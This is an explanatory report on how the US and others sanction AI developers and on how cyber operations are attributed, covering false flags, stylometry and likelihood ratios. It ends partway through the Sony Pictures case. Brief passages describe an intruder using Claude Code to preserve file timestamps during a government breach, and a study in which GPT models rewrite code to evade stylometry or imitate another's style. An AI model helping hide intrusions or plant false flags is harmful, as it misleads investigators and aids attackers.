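# Technical Evidence and the Sanctioning of AI Developers

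## What restrictions can be placed on an AI developer, and what must a government show first?

Economic restrictions let a government limit what a company may buy, sell, own or bid for without first convicting it of anything. The United States freezes assets, withholds export licences and shuts companies out of public contracts. For decades its targets were mostly arms makers, banks and drug traffickers, and later hacking groups, but they now include AI developers. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon named Alibaba and Baidu, which both build large AI models, among the companies it believes are aiding China's military (AFP, *Pentagon says Alibaba, Baidu and other tech firms aiding China's military*, Space War). Days later Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that an interagency panel had approved export restrictions on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer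 of open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), but that the administration had held back the listing to avoid friction with Beijing.

The case against an AI developer often starts from an indicator, a technical trace such as an IP address, a file or a payment record that links an act to an actor. An indicator shows an event, for example that a server in one city sent requests to a server in another at a certain hour. A restriction requires a conclusion about a company, and reaching one takes much more evidence.

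Suppose an American AI company notices that several thousand accounts have sent its model millions of similar prompts. It suspects a foreign rival of distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. To get from the logs to a sanction, somebody has to establish four things:

1. What was done. The logs show prompts and answers, but what the customer did with the answers afterwards happened somewhere else. A firm that tests models for a living can produce very similar traffic.
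2. From which machines or accounts. Investigators have to tie the accounts to one another, for instance through shared payment cards or matching hours of use.
3. By which organisation. The accounts may belong to a proxy service, a reseller that gives customers access to a model through accounts that hide who they are. Or they may belong to an engineer at the rival who was acting alone. Settling this link is what attribution means: finding that a particular person, organisation or state is responsible for an act.
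4. Why that meets the legal ground. Everyone may agree on the facts and still disagree about whether they amount to theft of a trade secret, or to a threat to national security.

Doubt builds up along the chain. An investigator might be 95% sure that the act took place, 90% sure which accounts were responsible if it did, and 70% sure which organisation was behind them if both of those findings are right. Together, these leave the investigator only about 60% sure that the company did it, before any lawyer has considered the fourth link. A confession or an intercepted message changes this estimate because it implicates the organisation directly.

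Each American restriction requires one overall determination rather than a separate test for each link. The wording of that determination differs from one instrument to the next.

### Blocking under the emergency powers act

Blocking is the most damaging of these measures. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers economic sanctions, freezes the target's property under US jurisdiction and forbids US persons to deal with it. An AI developer on OFAC's list would immediately lose its American cloud accounts, investors and paying customers. Since most dollar payments pass through American banks, it would lose much of its business elsewhere too. OFAC also extends the freeze to any company in which blocked parties together own at least half.

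The power to block an AI developer's property comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, and an executive order then sets out whose property the Treasury may block. The act exempts information and informational materials, and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they halted restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether the exemption would also protect free downloads of a blocked company's model weights.

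The main sanctions order for technical misconduct is Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in April 2015. The Federal Register (2015) lists three later orders amending it, the latest from June 2025, and a March 2026 presidential notice continuing the emergency, which lapses unless the President renews it every year. President Biden rewrote the order's grounds for sanctions in January 2025 (White House, *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2025). Two of those grounds directly concern AI developers.

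One ground covers whoever is "responsible for or complicit in" cyber-enabled activity from abroad that involves misappropriating intellectual property or confidential business information for commercial advantage. The other covers receiving or using such material commercially while knowing it has been "misappropriated", so it can reach a company that did no hacking itself. Under either ground, the conduct must also be "reasonably likely to result in, or have materially contributed to" a threat to US national security, foreign policy or economic health. Further clauses cover those who give material support, firms that the culprit owns or controls, people who attempted the conduct, and directors and senior executives.

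In June 2025, President Trump's *Executive Order 14306* (2025) changed "any person" to "any foreign person" in both grounds, so the cyber order no longer covers American developers.

The order sets no probability threshold for the finding, which it leaves to the Treasury Secretary, who must first consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of State. The working test is "reason to believe". The National Law Review's *DC Circuit Affirms OFAC's Broad Discretion to Deny De-Listing Requests* discusses this phrase as OFAC's own account of its standard. A filing in *Okko v. Lew* similarly attributes one listing, under a Belarus programme, to "information providing reasons to believe" that the party met the criteria.

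The government can rely on information that a criminal court would not admit. When the founder of a Peruvian airline asked to come off the sanctions list, the Treasury refused partly because of newspaper articles, and the appeals court found no error in that, according to Justia's *Zevallos v. Obama* (2015). Courts review these decisions under a "highly deferential standard", according to the D.C. Circuit (2020), the federal appeals court that hears many such cases.

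The public sees little of the reasoning behind a listing. When OFAC (2026) listed a Russian broker of hacking tools in February, its notice gave names, birth dates, tax numbers and the exact clause of the order under which each party was listed, but no evidence.

The target of sanctions may see little of the evidence against it. The emergency powers act allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge alone. The government can also withhold unclassified material, as two Panamanian businessmen found after OFAC listed them in 2016 under a parallel law on drug traffickers. When they asked for the administrative record, the evidence the agency had relied on, they received pages almost entirely blacked out to protect investigations and informants. OFAC then supplied a two-paragraph summary and, two months later, one of several pages. Judge Pillard, recounting the allegations in *Abdul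 Mohamed Waked Fares, et al. v. John E. Smith* (2018), warned that they were "wholly untested". The businessmen lost, largely because they had demanded the underlying evidence and had not challenged the accuracy of the summaries.

### The trade-secret law of 2022

Congress created a narrower tool with the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which took effect in January 2023. At least once a year, the President must send Congress a report naming foreign persons who have "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to US persons. The theft must also be reasonably likely to cause, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The report must also name significant supporters of the theft, and the chief executives and board members of the companies it identifies.

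The act defines "knowingly" to include cases where a person "should have known". Because it also covers those who knowingly "benefitted from" theft, a developer could qualify for sanctions by training on a dataset that it should have recognised as stolen, even if someone else stole it. The cyber order's ground for users of stolen material also requires "knowing", but does not extend it to cases where a person should have known.

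Once the President names a company, the act requires at least five of twelve possible sanctions. These include full blocking, placement on the Entity List (the export blacklist described below), a bar on federal purchases and a ban on American investment. The President can waive the sanctions in the national interest but must tell Congress within 15 days. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The scheme expires in January 2030.

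Nobody used the law for more than three years. The State Department made the first designations on 24 February 2026, naming Sergey Zelenyuk, his Russian company Matrix LLC (which trades as Operation Zero) and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). OFAC chose five sanctions for each company: blocking its property and limiting its bank loans, foreign exchange, bank transfers and investment.

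The evidence in that case was unusually good. According to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), an Australian named Peter Williams stole eight secret software exploits from his employer, a US defence contractor. IANS's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker in cyber theft case* (2026) reports that he had pleaded guilty the year before to stealing the tools and selling them to Operation Zero. An insider's guilty plea in a criminal court covers the first three links. The case therefore gives little indication of how the act would work where the government has only account logs.

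Distillation raises a further difficulty at the fourth link. Under federal law, information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it draws value from not being generally known. A commercial model's answers are available to anyone who pays. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, treats this as a gap in the law and recommends that Congress amend one of the bills now before it to declare distillation attacks connected to trade-secret theft. The memo also notes that a White House memorandum of April 2026 accused foreign entities of coordinated distillation but named no mechanism for holding them to account.

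### The Entity List

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls. Its Entity List names parties to whom exporters may send US goods, software and technology only with a licence. Each entry specifies which items need a licence and how strictly BIS will review applications. For some entries, the licence requirement also covers foreign-made products that rely on US technology.

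For an AI developer, being placed on the Entity List mainly affects access to chips and the tools for making them. A listing does not freeze the company's money or stop Americans from using its models. If listed, DeepSeek could keep publishing its weights much as before, but it would find it harder to get the advanced hardware that is important for training large models.

BIS can impose license requirements on an organisation under section 744.11 of the export regulations, *License requirements that apply to entities*, if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organisation has been or is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or "poses a significant risk of being or becoming involved" in them. The Supreme Court also used the phrase "specific and articulable facts" in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) to describe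 what a police officer needs before stopping and frisking someone.

The forward-looking half of the test sets the Entity List apart. A government may be able to show a significant risk that a company will become involved even if it cannot show past involvement. A 30% chance of involvement falls well short of proof but is arguably a significant risk. Under the regulation, the risk may also arise from circumstances outside the company's control, for example when its home government keeps blocking American inspectors from checking where goods ended up.

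BIS's five examples of relevant conduct include supporting terrorism, obstructing an inspection, and conduct that poses a risk of violating the export rules, which would cover chip smuggling. The examples are only illustrative, so they leave open whether distillation qualifies. The section also "may not be used to place any U.S. person" on the Entity List, so American companies cannot be listed under it.

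The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body, decides on additions by majority vote. It need not warn the target, and BIS can publish the change without inviting public comment. Under the same "reasonable cause" test, BIS can instead privately tell an exporter that sales to a particular customer now need a licence.

Meeting the test does not oblige a government to act. The panel approved listing DeepSeek, but foreign policy delayed the listing. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), no Chinese open-weight developer had been added to the Entity List over distillation as of 15 October 2026. The reach of existing listings has also shifted with diplomacy. In September 2025 BIS extended them to certain affiliates of listed companies, but within weeks it suspended that rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User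 Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

BIS can also avoid the problem of evidence by writing rules for whole categories of customer. On 19 November 2026 it began requiring licences for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The only fact to establish about the customer is where it or its ultimate parent has its head office, so no attribution is necessary. The drawback is that the rule applies to every company from those countries, including ones that nobody suspects of anything.

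### The Pentagon's list and the federal supply chain

The 1260H list is named after the section of the defence authorisation act for 2021 that requires the Pentagon to identify "Chinese military companies" operating directly or indirectly in the United States, using the most recent information available. A company can qualify if the Chinese military owns or controls it, or if it contributes to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian and defence industries. The Pentagon sends its findings to Congress in classified and unclassified forms.

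This test concerns the company's status, so the government can largely skip the first two links. It does not have to show that the company hacked, copied or smuggled anything. Server logs therefore matter little, and the relevant evidence is shareholdings, state awards, research partnerships and a factory's location in a particular industrial zone.

The direct effect is also limited. The listing imposes no formal sanctions but bars future Defense Department contracts, according to Ynetnews' *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* (2026). Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that the bar took effect on 30 June 2026 and applied to 188 listed firms, and that Alibaba denied any military ties and threatened to sue. Few Chinese AI companies sell to the Pentagon. They worry instead about their reputation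 and the possibility that tougher measures will follow, as Liu (2026) reported in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*. The Pentagon's reasoning is hard to infer from its handling of the list. In February it released a version that dropped two Chinese memory-chip makers, then withdrew it without explanation, and the June version restored both companies.

Two further statutes let agencies keep a supplier out of government systems, whether or not it is Chinese. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, the Defense Department may exclude a source from contracts for national security systems because of "supply chain risk", defined as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system to spy on it or degrade it. The department's acquisition and technology officials must jointly recommend exclusion after an intelligence risk assessment. The head of the agency must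 then find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

The civilian counterpart, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is similar but gives the supplier more procedural protection. The agency must normally notify the company, share the basis for its recommendation as far as national security permits, and allow 30 days for a reply. In urgent cases it can act first and notify later. Under the military statute, the department may withhold its reasons altogether if it judges that disclosing them would be more dangerous than withholding them, which also bars bid protests.

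Both statutes address risk, so the agency can act before any sabotage has taken place. But they are the only American instruments that require the official to consider whether a less severe measure would be enough; OFAC and the End-User Review Committee have no such duty.

### From suspicion to proof

A standard of proof is how convinced a decision-maker must be before acting. Lawyers describe standards in words and resist putting numbers on them, except for the ordinary civil standard, which means a probability above one half. The table lists the main tests roughly from least to most demanding.

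| Test | Where it applies | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to suspect | British sanctions | Facts that would lead a reasonable person to suspect involvement |
| Reason to believe; reasonable cause to believe | OFAC blocking; the Entity List | Facts that support a belief, which for the Entity List may concern future risk |
| Sufficiently solid factual basis | EU sanctions, when a court reviews them | At least one adequate reason that the authorities can back with evidence |
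| Preponderance of the evidence | Civil suits, including trade-secret suits | More likely than not |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Some US civil matters, often fraud | High probability |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal trials | No reasonable doubt of guilt |

The imagined case from earlier, at about 60%, would satisfy a British minister and very probably OFAC or BIS. It would narrowly succeed in a civil suit, but a criminal jury should acquit. If greater doubt about the organisation lowered the total to 40%, the company would win the civil suit but could still end up on the Entity List.

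The table omits "substantial evidence" because it is a different kind of test. An American court uses it to decide whether the agency's file contains enough relevant evidence for a reasonable mind to accept the agency's conclusion. The same file can pass this test for two opposite conclusions, so a judge may uphold a listing while thinking that the agency probably got it wrong.

Some laws also combine these tests. Under the trade-secret act, for example, the President may determine that a company should have known of a theft that is reasonably likely to result in a threat. Each qualifier is defensible alone, but together they allow severe sanctions on a company that did not know of the theft, for harm that has not happened.

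The emergency powers act lets the Treasury block property during an investigation, so that money is not moved before the evidence is gathered. This requires no finding, which is a lower threshold than for any measure in the table.

Under Britain's Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, a minister may list a person on "reasonable grounds to suspect" involvement in specified conduct, which under the 2020 cyber regulations means certain harmful cyber activity. The High Court applied this test in 2023 when it upheld the listing of Synesis, a Belarusian maker of video-surveillance software. It accepted that a minister can have reasonable grounds to suspect something without thinking it more likely than not. An urgent procedure lets Britain copy a listing by the United States, the EU, Australia or Canada for a short time without first meeting this test, but Britain must then establish its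 own grounds or let the listing lapse.

The Court of Justice set the EU's standard in the second *Kadi* judgment, of 2013, which concerned a Saudi businessman listed as a terrorist financier. It held that a listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis" and that judges must check whether at least one adequate reason is substantiated. The authorities have to show that their reasons are well founded, so the listed person does not have to disprove them. This standard is hard to place on a scale of probability, and its position in the table is a judgement about how it works in practice. An American court gives officials much more room, because it asks whether a reasonable official could have believed the allegation.

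The EU's 2019 cyber sanctions rules also distinguish listing a hacker or a company from attributing the attack to a state, which public debate often confuses. Attribution to a state remains a political decision for each member state, so the Council, which adopts EU sanctions, can stop at the third link without deciding which government, if any, was behind the organisation.

British and EU courts both allow secret evidence, with more protection for the target than a private showing to the judge. British courts can hold closed hearings in which a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, argues for the listed party but is not free to discuss the secret material with it. EU judges can examine confidential evidence themselves and decide whether the secrecy is justified. If they find it unjustified and the authorities still refuse to disclose the evidence, the court rules on the disclosed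 material alone.

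## How is a cyber operation traced to its author?

Since the 1990s, investigators of computer break-ins have worked on tracing an act to a machine and the machine to an organisation. They have developed a set of clues to look for and some rules for weighing them. AI companies now use both, with the same weaknesses, when they accuse a rival of misusing their models.

An attribution can stop at any of four levels. The lowest is a machine, such as the server that received the stolen files. The next is a group, which is a label such as "APT1" or "Turla" that analysts give to a set of intrusions they believe the same people carried out. The label does not identify who employs those people. The third level is an organisation, such as a company or an army unit, and the highest is a state. DomainTools, a company that sells data on internet domains, describes a continuum from "behavioral attribution",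 which rests on technical traces, to "primary attribution", which names whoever is behind them.

Economic restrictions usually have to name an organisation, because a bank cannot freeze the accounts of a group it knows only by a codename. OFAC listed the Lazarus Group under its codename in 2019, but it also identified the group as an arm of North Korean intelligence. Blaming a state raises further questions that forensic evidence cannot settle, such as whether a government is responsible for hackers it tolerates but does not direct. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, considers naming the ultimately responsible party largely a legal and political matter.

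Investigators tend to become less certain as they move from how an intrusion happened to who was responsible and why. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) points out that log files can often show how an intruder got in, while working out the motive takes hypotheses and judgement. One person's carelessness sometimes lets investigators link a group of intruders to an organisation. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike used registration data to link the online handle "cpyy" to a man named Chen Ping. Photographs that Chen had put online showed military hats and recognisable buildings, which led the researcher to a Chinese army office in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan found analysts at FireEye and Kaspersky more sceptical of this kind of work.

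### Addresses and domains

An IP address identifies a connection to the internet. The address in a victim's logs shows where the traffic last came from, and a competent intruder routes it through somebody else's machine. *Wave your false flags!* (Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, 2016) reports that most of the connections made by a group called Cloud Atlas seemed to come from South Korea, but were mostly passing through home routers that the group had hijacked. Both researchers worked at the time for Kaspersky, a Russian security firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024.

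Control servers make better evidence than addresses because they take money and effort to set up, so intruders tend to reuse them. If two break-ins use the same server, one team probably ran both. How much investigators can learn from a server depends on how the intruder obtained it. A hijacked machine leads to an innocent owner, a rented one to a hosting company with sign-up details and logs, and one that the intruder owns may lead to a physical location. The intruder's connection to collect the stolen data is the most revealing. Intruders nearly always hide it behind an anonymising service such as Tor, but sometimes they forget, and the hosting company then has their real IP address or at least their region.

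Hosting firms put many unrelated customers on neighbouring addresses, so an address near one used in an earlier attack is much weaker evidence than reuse of the same server. Domain registrations also need caution. Each record holds a date, a registrar and contact details, though registrars now hide most personal details from the public. Registrants enter the contact details themselves and can give a false name or a rival's.

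Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade's work on the Yemen Cyber Army, a supposed activist group that attacked Saudi targets in 2015, includes both strong and weak evidence of this kind. One email address had registered four of the group's domains, which firmly links the four. The researchers also suggested that a Russian group, Sofacy, might be behind the Yemen Cyber Army, partly because both favored Yandex email accounts, the same name server provider and the same block of IP addresses. The Yandex link is weak because millions of people use the service. The researchers acknowledged that none of this was conclusive and that Iran remained a possible culprit.

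### What the code gives away

Hackers, like other programmers, reuse code that works. How much a match between two programs proves depends on who else could have had the code. Researchers concluded with reasonable certainty that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also wrote a spying tool called Duqu, because the two shared key modules and the source code was not widely available. By contrast, The Cipher Brief notes that attackers used the same disk-wiping tool, RawDisk, against the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012 and Sony Pictures in 2014, yet investigators have mostly blamed Iran for the first attack and North Korea for the second.

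Groups can also share code without meeting, because source code leaks, developers change employers, and sellers may deal with more than one buyer. FireEye described "digital quartermasters", suppliers that provide the same software to several hacking groups.

Compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run, normally stamp a file with the time they created it. They may also include a debug path, the list of folders where the programmer kept the project. Such metadata can reveal a user name, an organisation's domain name or even an operation's codename, according to an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019). With timestamps from enough files, analysts can chart a group's working day and guess its time zone. An American indictment of five Chinese army officers in 2014 described control systems that went quiet at lunchtime,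 overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. That pattern fits an office in Shanghai, but Singapore, Taipei, Manila and Perth are in the same time zone.

Working hours and timestamps are also easy to fake. An intruder can reset a computer's clock or copy the date from another file. MITRE ATT&CK's *Indicator Removal* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking techniques, now lists a breach of Mexican government systems in which the intruder used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to preserve files' original timestamps.

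Language settings and stray words point to a programmer's native language. Kaspersky found Spanish settings and slang in a spying tool, including a main module named "Careto", slang for "face" or "mask". It thought a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use such words. But Cloud Atlas left Arabic text and "God_Save_The_Queen" in its BlackBerry malware, and Hindi characters in the Android version. Either its programmers had borrowed code from several places or they wanted to confuse investigators. Clumsy English in phishing emails was also once a useful clue, but chatbots can now write them in fluent English.

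A false flag is evidence planted to make an act look like someone else's. According to an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), two common methods are inventing an activist group to claim responsibility and using malware that investigators associate with somebody else. Turla, a hacking group that researchers widely link to Russia, used the second method in 2012 when a European victim was about to discover it. The group installed rare Chinese malware that communicated with servers in Beijing, then deleted its own tools. The victim's response team spent many hours pursuing the Chinese lead while Turla got away.

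Careless forgers give themselves away by planting clues that have no use except to mislead. In 2015 an unknown group spying on Peruvian institutions signed its malware with the stolen digital certificate that Stuxnet had used. The certificate had expired in 2010, so the signature could no longer help the malware pass security checks. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade could think of no reason to use it except to cast blame on Stuxnet's makers.

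### Evidence from outside the code

Rid and Buchanan found that the most convincing published evidence generally came from operators' mistakes. The man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he used again months later in a post containing his real email address. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to switch on Tor before logging in to a chat system that the FBI was watching. Both men were arrested, and mistakes like these are persuasive because nobody would deliberately expose themselves in this way. A mistake that points to somebody else deserves more suspicion, since a forger would want it to look like an accident.

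Somebody has to pay for the servers, domains and accounts that an operation uses. A card or bank transfer can lead to a person whose identity a bank has checked, and one card used for many accounts links those accounts. Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger, but the ledger shows only account numbers. Investigators usually get a name when the money passes through an exchange that checks its customers' identities. The name in a payment record may belong to a reseller, a front company or the owner of a stolen card rather than to the operation's author.

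The choice of victims is harder to disguise, because the attacker has to break into the places that hold what it wants. But several parties may want the same thing. Rid and Buchanan suggest that the theft of product designs may point to a range of competing companies in countries that engage in economic espionage. Hackers for hire make the choice of victims even less informative. The victims of a group called Wild Neutron included law firms, Bitcoin companies, property companies and a jihadist forum, and Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade could find no single interest that explained them all.

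Intelligence agencies can gather evidence that private investigators cannot, by intercepting phone calls, recruiting informants and breaking into the attacker's own network, where they may see the orders being given. Rid and Buchanan call the range of sources available to investigators the "aperture". After a series of break-ins at American defence and science agencies came to light in 1998, investigators combined log files with intercepts, human sources and overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. This kind of evidence can identify the organisation or state responsible, but informants can lie and agencies can misread an intercept. Publishing the evidence may also reveal how the agencies obtained it, so outsiders often have to take the conclusion on trust.

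### Coding style and what AI does to it

Stylometry tries to identify a writer from habits of style. In code, these include how a programmer names variables, spaces lines and structures instructions. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven language models to recognise who wrote each of about 12,000 pieces of code by 463 developers.

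In one of their datasets, solutions to programming puzzles, accuracy in identifying the programmer was 94% for C# but only 64% for C++. The researchers attributed the lower C++ accuracy to programmers solving the same puzzles in much the same way. The C# code also came from only four people, which probably made guessing easier. Errors clustered where different programmers had chosen the same solution, and samples shorter than 200 tokens (around twenty lines) showed too little of a programmer's style to identify who wrote them.

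The test was also easier than a real investigation because the model chose from a fixed list of authors, all of whom had supplied samples. An investigator with a piece of malware seldom has such a list, and a system built this way will name someone even if the true author is not on the list. Malware usually reaches investigators in compiled form, without its comments and layout, and several people may have worked on it. Researchers at the Black Hat security conference (2015) used the term "stylometry" for comparing many features across a family of spying tools, but stated in their slides that this was not authorship attribution. Even a correct match identifies only a programmer, and the investigator would still have to find out who the programmer was working for.

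AI models weaken stylometry further, since they can rewrite code without changing what it does. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) trained a classifier that identified which software project a piece of Java code came from with 95% accuracy. They then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite ten samples using several strategies, such as translating the code into C++ and back. Success depended heavily on how they prompted the models, and the rewritten code did not always work. Ten samples is too few to support a firm conclusion, and both models are several generations old. Two of the strategies had the model imitate a well-known programmer, a regional convention or an example of somebody else's code, as someone planting a false flag would want to do.

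Code that an AI model writes from scratch has a recognisable style, which belongs to the model rather than its user. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* reports up to 95.4% accuracy in identifying which of several models wrote a piece of C code. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) extends this to JavaScript and mentions a concern among researchers that models' styles may converge as they train on one another's output. Matching code to a model does little to identify the person using it, because the model may have millions of users. Its provider might know more if it has kept the prompts and the customer's payment details.

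### From clusters to competing hypotheses

Analysts usually start by clustering, or grouping intrusions that share servers, tools, targets or habits. Two firms can draw different boundaries around the same group because they disagree about which of these features should define it and because they have different data. An antivirus company sees malicious files, for example, while an internet provider sees traffic. Groups also sometimes work together, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) describes, and then shared tools and servers don't show which of them was responsible.

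Attackers can change files and addresses in minutes, so security firms have hoped that behaviour would prove more distinctive. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, checked this against two public databases of hacking groups. In the smaller one, with 152 groups, only 34% had a technique that no other group used. More groups, 73%, had software that no other group used, but this fell to 24% in the larger database of 800 groups. Even after combining everything they could extract, the researchers found no distinguishing behaviour for 64% of groups. This is partly because little has been written about the obscure groups. A technique may also look unique to one group only because nobody has yet reported another group using it.

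Having found a suspect, analysts should try to prove themselves wrong. A common way to do this is the "analysis of competing hypotheses", which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and prefers the explanation that conflicts with the least evidence. Imagine that someone has stolen designs from an American chip company, using malware that resembles a known group's tools:

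| Evidence | The known group did it | Another customer of the group's malware supplier did it | An outsider imitated the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The malware shares code with the group's earlier tools | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The operators kept office hours in the group's time zone | Fits | Fits if the customer is in the same region | Fits, since hours are easy to fake |
| The malware has a bug that the group fixed in its own copy two years ago | Hard to explain | Fits | Fits |
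| The files went to a server that the group once used and nobody had published | Fits | Fits if the supplier also rents out servers | Hard to explain |

The shared code first made investigators suspect the group, but it does not help distinguish between the three explanations. The old bug is evidence against the group, and the unpublished server is evidence against an imitator. The supplier's other customer best fits the evidence, provided that the supplier also rents out servers, so the analyst should check that next. The method only compares explanations that someone has listed, and the entries in the table are still judgements.

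### How much a clue should count

A likelihood ratio makes these judgements more precise. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if the accused is responsible, divided by its probability if the accused is not. If a piece of code appears in 80% of a group's tools and 10% of everyone else's, the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8.

The probability that the group is responsible also depends on the prior, which is how likely the group seemed before anyone looked at the code. If ten groups had seemed equally plausible, the prior would be 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 8 gives odds of 8 to 9, which is a probability of 8/17, or about 47%. The group is then slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty, even though the striking match might suggest an 80% or 90% chance that it is responsible.

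If the group carried out 100 of 1,000 similar intrusions, and the code appears in 80 of those and in 90 of the other 900, then the group accounts for 80 of the 170 intrusions that contain it.

Now add a second clue, an unusual control panel on the server, which also appears in 80% of the group's operations and 10% of everyone else's. If the two clues are independent, the ratio of 8 applies again and the probability rises to 88%. But suppose that both the code and the panel come from one supplier's kit. Anyone who has the code has bought the kit, and so probably has the panel as well. Among intrusions with the code, the panel might then turn up in 90% of the group's and 80% of everyone else's:

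| Clues found | Intrusions by the group | Intrusions by others | Probability that it was the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Code and panel, independent | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Code and panel, from the same supplier | 72 | 72 | 50% |

The second clue raises the probability by three points, instead of the forty-one it would add if the clues were independent. An analyst who assumed independence would be close to certain when the evidence supported only about even odds. A report that lists a dozen matching indicators may therefore contain only two or three separate pieces of evidence. The same problem arises with accounts at an AI company, where a shared payment card, shared addresses and matching hours of use may all come from one proxy service, regardless of who its customers are.

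Publicity also reduces a clue's value. Once a security firm has described the code in a report, others can copy it to save work or to shift blame. If the code then appears in 20% of other groups' tools instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio drops to 4 and the 47% probability falls to 31%.

The prior matters just as much. An investigator who initially thinks the group is 50% likely to be responsible would reach 89% on the same evidence that leads a more neutral colleague to 47%. Rid and Buchanan warn that prejudice can inflate the prior. They imagine Saudi officials who learn that local Shia activists carried out an attack and assume that Iran ordered it. Targets and motives can justify a high prior, but an analyst who uses them to set the prior should not count them again as evidence.

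Nobody knows the 80% and the 10% exactly. The 10% is especially hard to estimate because it depends on tools that investigators have never seen. Rid and Buchanan doubt that any formula can replace an analyst's judgement and warn that mathematics can give a false impression of precision. The calculation is still a useful check on that judgement, because the analyst has to estimate how often an innocent party would leave the same trace.

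### What "high confidence" means

Most published attributions give a level of confidence instead of a probability. In American intelligence reports, high confidence generally means a judgement rests on good information from several sources. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or its sources are doubtful.

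These confidence levels describe the evidence, while words such as "likely" describe the odds. Under the US intelligence agencies' analytic standards, each such word stands for a range of probabilities ("likely" means 55% to 80%), and analysts should not combine one with a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst could have high confidence that the odds are even, for instance if excellent sources showed that two groups had access to the stolen files but nothing showed which one had taken them.

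A high-confidence judgement can still be false, and "high confidence" does not correspond to any legal standard of proof. The rating applies only to the judgement it accompanies. A firm may have high confidence that one group carried out five intrusions but low confidence about who employs that group, and news reports can easily omit this distinction. Private firms have no common scale, so one firm's "high" may be another's "moderate".

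Securelist's *Wave your false flags!*, the blog post that introduced Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade's paper, argues that governments need more precise attribution than anyone else, especially when sanctions may follow. But when Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, studied governments' official public accusations over cyber operations, it found that only some mentioned evidence and only a few gave a level of confidence or likelihood.

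## How have public cyber attributions held up?

Some of the hacking accusations that governments have made against one another are now old enough to check against later evidence. In the best-documented cases, that evidence has mostly supported formal accusations against states. The clear failures usually came from quicker judgements, such as an alarmed official's first guess, a leak to a newspaper or a report that relied on a single clue.

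Public attribution of cyberattacks is fairly new. According to Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, the United States first publicly accused another government in 2014, when it charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. Few other countries made such accusations before 2017. American officials make them through criminal charges, sanctions, technical alerts and public statements. They often use several of these for one attack, sometimes years apart, which lets outsiders compare the first claim with fuller evidence released later.

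### Sony Pictures

On 24 November 2014, malware wiped computers across Sony Pictures Entertainment. A group calling itself the Guardians of Peace published the studio's films, documents and emails, and threats followed against cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, the FBI gave three technical reasons for attributing the attack on Sony to North Korea. The malware shared lines of code, encryption algorithms and methods of deleting data with earlier North Korean malware. IP addresses associated with North Korea had communicated with addresses written into the malware. The tools also resembled those used against South Korean banks and broadcasters in March 2013. The FBI said it had more evidence but could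 not publish all of it without exposing its sources.

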